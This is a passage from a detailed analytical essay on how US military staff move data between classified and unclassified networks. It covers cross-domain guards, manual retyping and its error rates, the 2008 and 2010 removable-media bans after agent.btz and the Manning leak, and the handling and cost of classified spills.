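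When a shared guard fails, about ten organizations lose their connection at once. A unit whose own guard failed could perhaps ask a neighboring unit to send an urgent file, but with a shared guard the neighbors are cut off too, and all of them need another way to move their data in the same hour. Supervisors are most likely to tolerate a disc or a retyped message at such times. Tenants also share security flaws, as the users of any popular guard do. For data that crosses several levels, DoDI 8540.01 therefore recommends considering one product between unclassified and Secret and a different one between Secret and Top Secret, though using two products loses some of the savings from standardizing.

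Tenants also lose control over which work gets done first. A commander who owned a guard could tell its administrator to start on a new file type that morning, although the change would still need approval. A tenant has to ask a provider that has other customers and may regard the request as minor. The provider can reasonably put a combatant command's data feed ahead of one battalion's spreadsheets, but the battalion still has to do without. Under the Army's policy, the battalion also can't switch to another cloud provider unless Garciga's office agrees.

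The approval rules give a unit in this position an awkward incentive to use removable media. The unit needs a general's signature and a decision from the ISRMC to run its own new guard after a provider has offered to help. It needs permission only from its authorizing official, or from a colonel acting for that official, to move the same data on removable media. The difference is reasonable, because a guard is a permanent connection while a disc carries one batch of files. But a commander who needs data moved this month, and can't use the shared service until next year, will find the disc much easier to authorize.

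## Retyping and relaying data by hand

Retyping data takes even less permission than moving it on a disc, because a person who can read one screen and type at another needs no drive, form or signature. Route Fifty's *Joint Forces Command shares data across security levels* (2009) gives the example of a Navy watch officer with the same text message for people on three networks, who types it separately on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret computers.

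Captain Timothy Spratto of Joint Forces Command said users often had to type the same message on more than one network, which led to errors and made them more likely to mishandle its classification. If a message takes two minutes to type, an officer who sends 30 of them during a watch and types each one three times types for three hours instead of one. The command was working on a gateway that would pass chat and whiteboard drawings between networks, so that users could type each message once.

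Staff need several networks because each holds different data they need for their work. Koelsch wrote that logistics data was on NIPRNet, data for commanding forces on SIPRNet, and much of the intelligence about the battlefield on JWICS. Service members in Afghanistan also used coalition networks, and had "piles of computer cases at their feet." Access systems can reduce the number of computers at each desk, but staff still have to retype data. In an opinion article for C4ISRNET, a retired major general and an executive at a company that sells such systems described a new Army Cyber Command headquarters that used them for 3,500 people and up to ten networks.

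Retyping is still common. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, found that military operations centers "largely" rely on swivel-chair processes. GAO uses the term for any retyping between systems, including those that merely store data in different formats, so the finding doesn't show how much of the work crosses a classification boundary. *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016), an Army technical report, covers only transfers that do cross one. Arnold wrote that manual transfer was often the standard method, but he included transfers by disc. Neither source gives a figure for retyping alone.

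### One map on two networks

Koelsch traced much of this work to the way the military specifies its software, and gave the example of a map display called a common operational picture. The display takes in reports of events, such as the position of a convoy, stores them in a database and draws them on a map.

Suppose a unit has one copy of this system on NIPRNet and installs a second on SIPRNet to plot Secret events. Both copies work properly, but neither receives the other's events, so an officer who wants to see everything has to look at two maps on two computers. An access system could show both maps on one screen, but it wouldn't combine them.

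To combine the two maps, the unit needs a guard that carries unclassified events up to the Secret copy. The source of those events has to supply them in a format the guard accepts. The Secret copy also needs a converter to put the guard's output into its database's format. If people on both networks need a current map, both copies need converters, and the two databases have to stay synchronized. Koelsch thought that without this work even "a flawless CDS" would not let the systems share data properly. Until somebody does it, a person who can see both maps has to relay information between them.

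The rules did little to make program managers plan for moving data between networks. According to Koelsch, the Joint Chiefs' interoperability certification did not require a program to declare exchanges between copies of its own system on different networks. A system could therefore pass and still be unable, as he put it, to "interoperate with itself." He expected managers to put off cross-network transfer until after the first version was in use. The delay made sense for a manager with a deadline and a budget, because other people would have to retype the data.

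Planning for several networks doesn't always eliminate manual work either. Koelsch praised a system that Army intelligence fielded for Iraq in 2004. It gathered operational and intelligence data at the Top Secret level and let people on lower networks query it. The Army delivered it as part of DCGS-A, its main intelligence system. In May and June 2012, Army testers tested a later version of DCGS-A. The software that combined reports was only in the enclave for the most sensitive intelligence, while most of the data it needed was Secret. The department's operational test office, DOT&E, reported that this layout forced "unnecessary foot traffic" and extra exchanges through the guard. The two enclaves also used different database structures, and performance improved markedly once the Army gave both the same one. DOT&E judged the tested version not operationally effective, though it had other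 faults.

Koelsch called commanders' breaches of transfer policy "acts of civil disobedience against cyber leadership" and hoped the commanders took some precautions. He didn't say in his testimony how many of these breaches involved retyping data, which commanders can often do without breaking any obvious rule.

### Fire missions and target lists

Artillery exercises provide some of the clearest examples. At Dynamic Front 22, a multinational exercise, an Italian liaison team brought an unclassified system for directing artillery fire. The team could not change the system's classification without more resources and another approval, and the US Army's authorization for the exercise network did not cover it. According to the Field Artillery Association's *Dynamic Front 22*, the liaison officer had to process every fire mission by swivel chair, which significantly increased the time each one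 took. An Army publication on DVIDS, a military media service, describes the same relay between allied operators, where one passes on the data and the other types it in. Both sources describe the delay as significant, but neither gives it in minutes, and the difference between one minute and ten would matter a great deal for a target that can drive away.

According to the GAO audit, U.S. Central Command reported that it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours after it adopted new tools for sharing and processing data. The command was assessing its own project, and better processing may account for much of the gain, so the figure is at most a loose upper limit on how much manual transfer had slowed the work. Central Command's planners also used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff and combine it in documents and slides. Now that the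 operations and logistics data systems are connected, planners can see supply problems in a plan immediately.

Better figures may be scarce because the people doing the work don't report it. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)*, which covers assessments from 2012, found that workarounds usually kept critical missions going but increased operators' workload. Operators often regarded the faults behind the workarounds as maintenance or design issues and did not report them. The finding covers systems that failed to work together for any reason, not only because they were on different networks.

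### Why supervisors allow it, and which checks it skips

The Department of Defense doesn't appear to have published a general permission to retype data, so the reasons for tolerating it are partly guesswork. Retyping an unclassified delivery time into a Secret plan discloses nothing and connects no networks, so the approval boards have no device to examine. Administrators also can't block retyping the way they can disable a disc drive, because people whose jobs require both networks need a screen and keyboard for each.

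Retyping from a higher network to a lower one is much harder to defend. It is acceptable only if the information is releasable at the lower level, and the person typing may be the only one who judges that. In the manual procedure Arnold describes, a designated security officer reviews the data first. Arnold adds, on anecdotal evidence, that these officers tend to hold back anything they are unsure about. Someone who is confident that a sentence is unclassified but expects the officer to refuse it has a reason to type it straight into an email.

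A person who retypes data from one computer into another skips every automated check a cross-domain guard would make. No filter searches the text for forbidden words, and no software checks the label. The transfer also leaves no proper audit trail. The two computers' logs might show that someone opened a Secret document at 10:05 and sent an unclassified email at 10:10, but they would not show that the person copied a sentence from the document into the email.

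Some of the missing checks don't matter, though, because a person who reads a number and types it can't pass on a virus or the hidden text in an Office file. For low-to-high transfers, where malicious content is the main worry, retyping may even be safer than a guard. Arnold calls manual transfer insecure, but he relies on a 2004 conference paper and is mainly thinking of discs, which can carry malware. The serious loss of security is in high-to-low transfers, where the guard's word search and a second reader might have caught a secret.

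Automation can leave people to do exactly those transfers by hand. A data diode is a device that physically restricts data to one direction, usually toward the more classified network. Arnold notes that organizations with a diode use manual methods to send data the other way. He also found that the Army's Intelligence and Security Command had apparently certified Radiant Mercury only for low-to-high transfers, although this widely used guard can work in both directions.

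### How many errors retyping adds

Suppose a clerk copies 200 records an hour, each with eight fields, and gets 1 percent of the fields wrong. That is 1,600 fields and 16 errors an hour, or 128 errors in an eight-hour shift. If the errors are independent, about 7.7 percent of the records (1 − 0.99⁸) will contain at least one, or about 15 of every 200. At this rate the clerk would have to fill a field every 2.25 seconds, which is possible only if the fields are short.

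There seems to be no published error rate for retyping between military networks, but medical researchers have measured error rates for similar work. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The last column below applies its rates to the clerk's 1,600 fields.

| Method | Fields with errors | Errors per hour |
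|---|---|---|
| Two people enter the data separately, and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 2.2 |
| One person enters the data | 0.29% | 4.6 |
| Staff find the information in medical records and extract it | 6.57% | 105 |

An error rate of 1 percent may be too high for a clerk who copies a fixed list of coordinates, since that resembles single entry. It is probably too low for an analyst who picks the relevant facts out of a long report and fits them into another system's categories, which is closer to extraction. *Error rates in a clinical data repository* found that people made significantly more mistakes in text fields than in numerical ones.

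Distraction probably makes retyping errors more common. In *Lost in Transcription*, a study of hospital staff who copied blood glucose readings from a device into patients' charts while also caring for patients, 13 percent of the values were inaccurate and another 7.4 percent were missing. A watch officer who retypes data also has other duties.

The size of an error depends on which digit is wrong. In an eight-digit military grid reference, a wrong first digit moves the point by at least 10 kilometers, which somebody will probably notice on the map. A wrong fourth digit moves it by 10 to 90 meters, which looks plausible but could put an artillery shell on the wrong building.

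A guard doesn't introduce typing errors, but it passes along any mistake already in the file, and exporting to an accepted format can lose information. With a diode, the receiving side cannot send an acknowledgment, so if its computer is down, the data is lost and the sender may not know. Operators can send everything twice, which makes a loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### When retyping is faster

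Retyping a single coordinate is almost always faster than sending it through a guard. It takes a few seconds, and the person knows that in advance. The official route can also stall before the file reaches a guard. Officials told GAO that authority to classify data does not include authority to move it between classification levels, and that this contributes to some of the largest delays in sharing data.

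The advantage of retyping shrinks as the amount of data grows. At 200 records an hour, each record takes 18 seconds to retype. Suppose sending a file through the guard takes ten minutes of an officer's time, and the file arrives two hours after the officer starts. With fewer than about 33 records, retyping is both less work and faster. Between 33 and 400 records, the guard saves the officer effort, but the retyped data still arrives sooner. Above 400 records, the guard is better on both counts. An officer with an urgent list of 100 records would therefore spend half an hour retyping them, even with a working guard available.

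The time these choices take adds up when the same data has to cross every day. An office that retypes 30 records an hour around the clock spends more than 1,300 hours a year on it, but that is nine minutes of each hour, which hardly seems to justify applying for a new connection.

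## The removable-media bans of 2008 and 2010

Videos and databases of 100,000 reports cannot be retyped, so service members who had to move them between computers often used discs or flash drives. The Department of Defense banned flash drives in 2008, after malware spread on them. In 2010, it stopped most copying to removable media on SIPRNet, after an Army analyst gave Secret files to WikiLeaks.

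People relied on removable media for several reasons. Nakashima's Washington Post investigation, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (2011), reported that officers in the field used flash drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. In *Military Bans Disks, Threatens Courts-Martial to Stop New Leaks* (2010), Shachtman cited a military source who said that classified computers often had a slow network connection or none. Koelsch wrote that removable media spread as a way to cross between domains because "networks and systems lack organic CDS capabilities", meaning they had no built-in transfer function. His explanation fits a planner moving a file from NIPRNet to SIPRNet, but not a unit moving a file between two Secret laptops when the connection has failed. The same drive could do both jobs, so a ban aimed at one would also stop the other.

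### The 2008 infection

Agent.btz is a worm, a malicious program that copies itself between removable drives and computers. It had circulated on the internet for months before it turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. In October, NSA analysts noticed it on SIPRNet, where infected machines were trying to contact an outside computer for instructions on which files to steal. It had also reached JWICS. The analysts told the NSA's director on October 24, and by the next afternoon they had tested a program that answered the worm's signal and shut the worm down. The rest of the clean-up was slow because staff had to take infected computers offline one at a time and reformat their drives.

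Officials have given different accounts of how the worm got in. Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He later told an audience in New York that the person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one (Garamone, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, 2010). If so, this was an ordinary low-to-high transfer by someone who probably just wanted to get a job done.

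Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that someone in Afghanistan, where most of the infections occurred, had first used the drive at an internet cafe. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection, so Lynn's version may be more definite than the evidence supported.

The damage is also in dispute. Lynn called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever, but Nakashima's sources said no evidence had emerged that the worm reached its controller or delivered any secrets. Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that some officers involved doubted a spy agency was behind it, because the code was a variant of a known worm and fairly easy to contain. Even on the mildest account, the worm had crossed a gap that officials trusted. Lynn told his New York audience that, until then,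 the department had not believed anyone could break into its classified networks.

### A ban without a substitute

U.S. Strategic Command, then responsible for defending military networks, banned removable drives in November 2008. *Under Worm Assault, Military Bans Disks, USB Drives* (Shachtman, 2008) cites an internal Army email that applied the ban to CDs and all other removable storage on SIPRNet and NIPRNet. Later official descriptions cover fewer kinds of media. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator drone virus* lists only memory sticks, thumb drives and camera cards, but adds JWICS to the networks covered. The Army email may have gone further than the order, or the command may soon have allowed discs again. Koelsch wrote that the only alternative offered was an exception for limited transfers by CD or DVD.

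The ban made it harder to share information within a war theater, as Route Fifty's *Malware targets U.S. military computers* (2008) noted within weeks. Nakashima called the ban the most controversial order of the operation. New infections subsided in early 2009, but the ban, the shutdown program and the cleaning were all under way at once, so it's impossible to say how much the ban contributed. Technicians could also have slowed the worm by turning off autorun, the Windows feature that starts a program as soon as someone plugs in a drive.

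Commanders didn't know how far the worm had spread, so they had good reason to ban removable drives, which they could do in a day. It is harder to justify leaving the ban in place for fifteen months before offering a safer way to use the drives.

Strategic Command relaxed the ban on February 12, 2010. *Military eases thumb drive, flash media bans* (Garamone, 2010) quoted the command's deputy commander, Vice Admiral Carl Mauney, who promised kits of scanning hardware and software, first for units in Afghanistan. Drives had to be government property and on an inventory, and the Defense Department would audit users at random. *Permission Granted for Some Removable Media* (Kenyon) quoted Robert Schrier, one of the officials responsible, as saying that anyone who read the new policy would not be "doing cartwheels". It reported that users had to exhaust every other option first and that unit commanders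 could still refuse.

Nothing changed at first for most soldiers and airmen. The Army kept its own ban while it worked out procedures, and so did the Air Force, according to *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network* (Hoggatt, 2010). Koelsch, an Army colonel, cites what appears to be the same February order as the directive that restricted removable media, presumably because the Army's ban was still in place.

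Mauney expected that some commanders would not bother with drives again, because people had "trained themselves" to move information in other ways. He regarded this as successful adaptation. At least one Army office in Iraq moved information by burning it to CDs.

### Discs in a brigade's intelligence office

Chelsea Manning, then a private first class known as Bradley Manning, was an intelligence analyst at a base east of Baghdad. Chief Warrant Officer Joshua Ehresman, who was responsible for her office's intelligence products, testified at her court-martial that analysts burned classified files to CDs because the files were too big to email to each other or to their Iraqi counterparts (Freedom of the Press Foundation, *United States vs. PFC Bradley E. Manning*, unofficial transcript, 2013).

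They also burned discs as backups. Downloading a single item took between 20 minutes and five hours. Every analyst's laptop crashed at least once every few days, and Manning's crashed at least daily. Repeating a five-hour download took more than 40 percent of a 12-hour shift. Ehresman testified that burning discs was permitted and common, that the office had no rules about what analysts could copy from SIPRNet, and that analysts didn't always mark the discs. Kyle Balonek, another warrant officer, also described others making backup copies, according to Frontline's *Witnesses Testify About WikiLeaks Suspect's Computer Skills* (2013).

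Koelsch's diagnosis therefore explains only part of what happened in this office. Giving a file to Iraqi officers meant moving it between domains, and a better CDS might have helped. But most of the backups stayed on the Secret side, and analysts made them because the network there was unreliable.

Supervisors tolerated much worse violations. About a year after agent.btz, analysts routinely loaded SIPRNet with music, films and games from Iraqi street markets, exposing it to viruses, according to court documents described by The Washington Times (2011). Captain Thomas Cherepko, who managed the network at the base, said he did not know of anyone being disciplined for it, the Press Herald reported. Manning also used a disc to move a compression program from NIPRNet to her SIPRNet computer, and said she had not tried to hide it. Punishment came only after the leak, when fifteen staff were disciplined,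 according to eWeek's *Army's Lax Security Revealed in Manning Hearing on WikiLeaks Breach*. A general admonished Cherepko for failing to ensure that the brigade was properly certified, according to O'Brien's notes on the hearing.

*Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (O'Brien, 2013) is a transcript of Manning's statement to the court, in which she described her own copying. From late December 2009 to early January 2010, she copied two databases of military incident reports, one from Iraq and one from Afghanistan, to a rewritable CD. She said she labeled the CD, kept it in the open and meant it for anyone in the office who needed the reports when SIPRNet was down. On January 8 she carried the CD out in her pocket, copied its contents to her own laptop and returned it at her next shift. She sent the reports to WikiLeaks on February 3, while on leave in the United States.

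These dates rule out the relaxation of the ban as an explanation for the leak. In December 2010 Shachtman wrote that the military had lifted its ban in February and that Manning began passing files to WikiLeaks "shortly thereafter". By Manning's account, she made her first submission nine days before Strategic Command relaxed the ban. She had also taken the files out on a CD, while the relaxation applied to flash drives, which the Army continued to prohibit.

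### Whether friction caused the leak

A slow and unreliable network gave Manning's office a reason to burn discs, and she walked out with one of them. She said she leaked the files to start a public debate about the wars, a motive that a faster network would not have changed. She tried The Washington Post and The New York Times before turning to WikiLeaks. The Federation of American Scientists quotes her telling the court that the disclosures "were my own decisions".

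Her later copying was not for backups either. On February 15 she burned a diplomatic cable to disc, took the disc to her quarters and sent the cable to WikiLeaks. At the same time she burned a video of a helicopter attack, which she planned to give to the news agency Reuters.

Even the first disc may not have begun as a backup. Manning had been researching WikiLeaks since late November 2009, about a month before she made the disc, and she gave her account while pleading guilty to some of the charges, when an innocent beginning would have helped her. But Ehresman and Balonek both testified that such backups were normal, so her account is plausible, though it probably can't be confirmed.

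Friction did help Manning avoid notice. Ehresman recalled nine or ten enlisted analysts in the office. If ten analysts each burned two discs a week, a supervisor would have had to find the one that mattered among about 80 a month. Witnesses also described so many games and films in the room that she could have copied files largely unnoticed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bradley Manning remembered as a computer whiz* (2013). If nobody else in the office had burned discs, somebody might have asked what she was doing.

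Removable media also affected the size of the leak. Without a disc drive, Manning could still have memorized a report or taken out a few printed pages, but not two whole databases. Better networks and disabled drives would probably have made the leak much smaller, even if she still wanted to disclose something.

### The orders of late 2010

On November 27, 2010, the new U.S. Cyber Command issued CTO 10-133, an order against copying data from SIPRNet to removable media. The Army agency that ran the Pentagon's computers explained the order to users in a notice, U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *Protection of Classified Information on DoD SIPRNet* (2010). The agency admitted that "unauthorized data transfers routinely occur on classified networks using removable media", but gave no figures. It wrote that all organizations had to disable writing to such media by default, and did so on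 its own SIPRNet machines on December 8.

The Air Force went further on December 3, when Major General Richard Webber ordered airmen to "immediately cease use of removable media" on SIPRNet. On its face, the order covers reading a disc as well as writing one. Shachtman, who obtained the order, reported that violators risked a court-martial. Webber conceded that the ban "could impede timeliness on mission execution" but offered no other way to move the data. Shachtman's military source likened the ban to taking away workers' hammers.

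The 2008 ban was a response to the danger of an honest user carrying malware into military networks. In 2010 the danger was a thief carrying secrets out under cover of a tolerated habit, and few controls work well against both threats.

| Control | Honest user carries malware in | Thief carries secrets out |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on flash drives | Removes the worm's main carrier | Does little if users can still burn discs |
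| Malware scan | Catches code the scanner recognizes | Does nothing |
| Disabling the ability to write | Does little, since computers can still read infected media | Stops bulk copying to media |
| Named users and logged transfers | Helps trace an infection | Makes unusual copying easier to notice |

### Exceptions, kiosks and Koelsch's alternative

The Army agency allowed exceptions to its write ban from the first day. An organization had to show a valid mission requirement and name each person and computer that needed to write to media. Only the agency's executive director could approve the request. Units with an urgent need at night could call a help desk.

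Being one of the named individuals gradually became a job. Defense contractors now appoint data transfer agents, who sign the form described earlier and move files for their colleagues. Investigators then have only a short list of people to question, and everyone else can work on machines that can't write to a disc. But colleagues have to wait for an agent, and a unit with only one has no approved way to burn a disc while that person is asleep or on leave. A commander with an urgent file will want to appoint more agents, but the list offers little protection if half the office is on it.

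Parts of the department also set up scanning kiosks, where users could have the files on their media checked and cleaned before transfer. Koelsch thought that making removable media safer in this way was "solving the wrong problem", since users still had to carry a disc or drive and each site had to install and manage its own kiosk. He accepted that the restrictions had been necessary but objected that they had come with "no reasonable alternatives".

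His own alternative was to extend the Automated Message Handling System, which already used security labels to route formal military messages to several networks. Users would attach files through a web page, and the system would scan them for malware and send them across without removable media. He suggested requiring two people to review each package before release. A foreign disclosure officer, who decides what allies may see, could then approve it. In an emergency, the commander could approve it personally.

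The proposal built on software that the department had already approved and that connected to the right networks, but Koelsch admitted that someone would first have to study whether the system could handle the load. The review would also take time, and he recommended the system mainly for files that were not urgent. People are most tempted to break the rules for urgent ones. The system also would not have helped the users Shachtman's source described, whose computers were often offline, or Manning's colleagues, whose laptops kept crashing. They needed reliable computers and a proper local backup.

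### Compliance after the bans

There is little public evidence on how well people obeyed the bans. One Defense Department insider told Shachtman in December 2010 that the general perception was still "business as usual". Only about 60 percent of military machines then had software that automatically warned of unusual behavior. In 2011 a virus infected computers used to operate Predator drones, and F.E. Warren Air Force Base named flash media as a possible cause. This is weak evidence that anyone broke the ban, particularly as some units had permission to use drives.

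The 2025 copy of DISA's checklist still included the default from late 2010. The checklist doesn't show whether the default is followed in practice, and the inspector general doesn't appear to have published an audit of removable media in 2025 or 2026 that would.

The closest recent audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024), covered phones and tablets at U.S. European Command, parts of U.S. Special Operations Command and DISA. None of them had kept an accurate inventory of their classified devices, according to Air Force Times' *Combatant commands mishandled classified mobile devices, audit finds* (2024). The rules for flash drives also depend on inventories, and a drive is cheaper than a phone and easier to lose, so the finding gives some reason to doubt that drive inventories are accurate. The Inspector General's *Evaluation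 of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) deals with unapproved messaging and doesn't settle the question either.

### Documents removed from SIPRNet in 2026

The department's latest known restriction on SIPRNet limited what people could read there. The Secretary of Defense Orders Book records where ships, units and weapons are and whether they are available, and senior officers use it to register objections to orders. On August 30, 2026, The Washington Post reported that several generals and admirals had used it to object to prolonging large-scale operations against Iran. Within days, the department had removed decades of documents associated with the book from a SIPRNet portal, according to three people cited in *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026).

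A department spokesman declined to discuss the change but did not dispute it. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon tightens classified access after Iran warnings* repeated the account and credited the Post, so it is not independent confirmation. The department gave no reason for the change, but the timing strongly suggests it was responding to the leak.

Removing documents is a blunter measure than the 2010 order, which did not change what analysts could read. Removal may also do less to prevent this kind of leak, since an officer who has read an objection can describe it to a reporter without copying anything. A former defense official told Lamothe and Horton that commanders and their staffs use the book for urgent decisions, such as sending aircraft from one command to another, and that the change would slow this work. It was not clear whether the documents were still available elsewhere. If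 the department has moved them to a Top Secret network, a planner on SIPRNet will need a high-to-low transfer to find out whether a ship is available. Nobody has yet reported a workaround, but the quickest one would be to telephone a colleague who still has access.

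## Classified information spilled onto unclassified networks

Security staff call it spillage when classified information ends up on an unclassified computer, for example because someone burned a disc or retyped a paragraph that contained it. Anyone who notices a spill has to report it, while workarounds that don't cause a spill usually leave no record, so spill counts seem like a possible measure of how often people bypass the approved route.

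The current official definition of spillage is in NIST's entry for a synonym, *contamination*. It covers any security incident that puts classified information or Controlled Unclassified Information on a system not authorized to hold it. Controlled Unclassified Information is sensitive material, such as personnel records, that is not classified but still needs protection. NIST's *spillage* entry gives the older 2015 wording, which covers only classified information. An agency that switched to the newer wording could report more spills without any change in behavior.

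Whether an incident is a spill depends on where the data ends up, not on who read it or what anyone intended. A leak is a deliberate disclosure, often to a reporter, and espionage is passing secrets to a foreign power. One person can commit both a spill and a leak, as Manning did when she copied SIPRNet reports to her own laptop (a spill) and then sent them to WikiLeaks (a leak). An officer who describes a Secret document to a reporter in conversation leaks it without spilling anything.

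### How staff clean up a spill

A Department of Defense manual on protecting classified information (2022), in an edition with Air Force additions, names email as the most common way that spills happen. A typical case would be a logistics officer retyping a paragraph from SIPRNet into an unclassified email to three colleagues when one sentence in it gives a Secret delivery date.

One of the colleagues recognizes the date and tells the security manager, by secure telephone if possible. The Committee on National Security Systems' *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008), which sets the minimum response for all federal agencies, also requires immediate notice to an incident response center, the information's owner and the manager responsible for the system's security.

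Technicians then isolate the four computers and the mail server's copies. They have to hurry because most backup systems run at night, and by morning the sentence could be on the backup tapes too. Staff must treat every affected device as Secret until they have verified the clean-up. Meanwhile, the owner checks whether the date is classified. Investigators also trace where the email went, including anyone a colleague forwarded it to.

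The cleaning method depends mainly on the data's classification level. Technicians can overwrite a drive that held Secret data and put it back into service. The Department of Defense has no approved way to overwrite a drive that held Top Secret data, so the unit must destroy it or reserve it for Top Secret work. The Committee on National Security Systems lets an agency postpone full wiping so that people can keep working, as long as the agency still controls the equipment and isolates the data, and the owner doesn't object.

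A formal inquiry has to address at least 15 questions, including what caused the spill and whether the information was properly classified. If the inquiry finds a compromise, the department may assess the damage to national security, and it aims to finish that assessment within six months. Under the manual, commands should not treat discipline alone as an adequate response and should consider what else contributed to the spill. An investigator could therefore record that the officer's guard was out of service that afternoon, though there is no public evidence of how often investigators record such outages.

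### What the Navy paid

The most detailed published cost figures are for the Navy, and they are old. They come from the Washington Times' *Classified spillage* (2009), which cited an October 2008 Navy report and an anonymous defense official. The official said the contractor EDS charged $11,800 to fix each spill on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a largely unclassified network of more than 350,000 computers. The Navy was paying EDS about $5 million a year for this work.

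The published counts are hard to reconcile with that price. The report listed 52 incidents in fiscal 2008, which would have cost about $614,000 at $11,800 each. It also gave an average of 36 "electronic compromises" a month, or 432 a year, which would have cost $5.1 million at the same price. Since the article describes the 432 as computers, EDS probably charged by the computer. The average incident would then have involved about eight computers and cost about $98,000. If all the computers belonged to the 37 incidents on the intranet, the average would be about $138,000.

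The official complained that 432 new laptops would cost no more than $650,000. A Navy spokesman called the price fair because a spill could affect from one or two laptops to 7,000 computers and the systems they share. The spokesman had the better argument for spills by email, since replacing a laptop doesn't remove a secret from the mail server, but the official's point is stronger for a file that never left one machine.

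The payments to EDS also don't include the time of security staff, investigators, and users who had to work without their computers. Neither the Navy nor the Department of Defense appears to have published staff hours per incident.

### Military email sent to Mali

In July 2023 the Financial Times reported that people had for years been sending email meant for US military addresses (.mil) to addresses on Mali's domain (.ml). Johannes Zuurbier, a Dutch entrepreneur who managed Mali's domain, noticed the problem in 2013 and tried several times to warn American officials. He began collecting the messages in January 2023 and had almost 117,000 by July (Ogao, 2023, *US military emails sent to Mali because of common typo*).

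None of the messages is known to be classified. Taylor (2023), in *Sensitive U.S. military information has been sent to Mali for years*, noted from the newspaper's report that none had a classification marking and many were spam. Others contained medical data, passport details, ships' crew lists or passwords, and some had labels such as "For Official Use Only". Military Times (2023) reported that one gave the Army chief of staff's travel plans for a visit to Indonesia.

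An unmarked message could still have contained classified information. But email from SIPRNet can reach an internet address only through a CDS, so classified information could have reached Mali only if a guard had wrongly released it or somebody had already spilled it onto an unclassified system. So nobody has shown that the Mali emails were spillage under the 2015 definition, but many of them probably were under the current one, because they put sensitive unclassified information on a server in Mali.

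The department said it had known of the problem since 2015. By 2023 DISA was blocking outgoing email to 135 Malian domains and subdomains, and that July it blocked all of .ml, with exceptions for legitimate messages. A department spokeswoman said that none of the reported emails had come from a department address, but the Financial Times reported that military staff were among the senders. Both statements can be true if the staff used personal email accounts, which the department said it could not control.

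Many of the other senders were travel agents and contractors, whose email the department couldn't block either. In the Department of Defense's *Unauthorized Disclosure Due to Typographical Errors* (2024), Chief Information Officer John Sherman asked other agencies, allies and contractors to take their own precautions. Nextgov's *Typos could steer sensitive messages to Mali, DOD warns* (2024) pointed out that this was about a decade after Zuurbier first noticed the errors.

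Transfer friction explains very little of this case. It may be one reason some staff used personal accounts, but a faster cross-domain guard would not have stopped a travel agent from leaving out a letter.

### WikiLeaks files on unclassified computers

The WikiLeaks documents caused the opposite problem, because they were undoubtedly classified but anyone with an internet connection could read them. Publication doesn't declassify a document, so a government employee who opened one on an unclassified office computer put classified data on a system not approved for it.

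The military services at first applied the rule strictly. In August 2010, after WikiLeaks published reports from Afghanistan, Joint Base Charleston's *AF issues guidance on WikiLeaks* (2010) warned airmen that downloading the material would be a formal classified incident and that the Air Force would confiscate and sanitize the computer. Under the Navy's stricter guidance, Marine Corps Air Station Yuma (2010) told its staff that even viewing the material counted as a willful security violation and that a security manager could suspend the person's clearance.

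WikiLeaks began publishing diplomatic cables that November, and on January 11, 2011, the acting under secretary of defense for intelligence relaxed the clean-up rules for the leaked files. The Department of Defense's *Notice to DoD Employees and Contractors on Protecting Classified Information* (2011) still barred staff from opening them, but if someone did so inadvertently, the local information assurance manager only had to log the event and delete the file, with no incident report or further wiping. All other spills still required the full response. The notice cited the extent of the compromise and the "prohibitive cost" of normal procedures. At the Navy's price of $11,800 per computer, cleaning 1,000 computers would have cost $11.8 million.

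The department was right to stop paying to wipe office computers over cables that were already on public websites, because wiping a computer could do almost nothing to protect a published cable. There is still a reasonable case for keeping published documents classified, since otherwise anyone could declassify a secret by leaking it.

The change also shows how much a spill count depends on reporting rules. Suppose 20 people in an office opened cables by accident in December 2010 and another 20 did so in February 2011. The office should have filed 20 incident reports in December and none in February. In its *Notice to Contractors Cleared Under the National Industrial Security Program* (2011), the Defense Security Service also waived incident reports for contractors, but it asked companies to forward their records of each occurrence for data collection. The same mistake could therefore enter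 a central record if a contractor made it at a company's office, but only a local log if a department employee made it.

### Which spills friction could cause

Apart from accidents with published documents, most spills have one of four causes, and friction plays a different part in each.

| Cause | Example | Could friction drive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyping | A sender picks the wrong address from a list | Rarely, though retyping the same message on several networks gives more chances for error |
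| Wrong marking | An author marks a Secret file "unclassified" and the guard releases it | Sometimes, if the author chose the lower marking to avoid a delay |
| Later reclassification | An agency decides that last year's unclassified email contained a secret | No, because the data was already there |
| Deliberate shortcut | A planner carries a file from SIPRNet to NIPRNet on an unapproved drive | Yes, if the approved route is slow or missing |

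These causes can be hard to tell apart when an incident is described only briefly. The Navy report described a September 2008 incident, two months before the ban on flash drives, in which classified data moved from a Secret network to an unclassified one on such a drive. This was probably a shortcut. In another incident, a user typed classified information into a document on an unclassified network. The user may have been avoiding a guard, or may have remembered a fact without realizing it was classified.

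Official categories don't separate these causes either. The Air Force's tracking form in the Department of Defense manual sorts incidents as inadvertent, negligent or willful. The logistics officer who retyped the paragraph chose to bypass the guard but did not mean to disclose the delivery date. An investigator could reasonably call the spill inadvertent or negligent, but neither label would record that the officer was in a hurry. The form has 13 columns, including one for corrective action, but none for whether an approved route existed or how long it would have taken.

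### Why the count needs a denominator

Even a count of only the spills caused by deliberate shortcuts would miss most such shortcuts, because most don't cause a spill. If the officer had retyped only unclassified sentences, there would have been no spill. Low-to-high shortcuts don't normally cause one either. If Lynn's account of agent.btz is right, the person who carried the worm onto SIPRNet may have spilled nothing.

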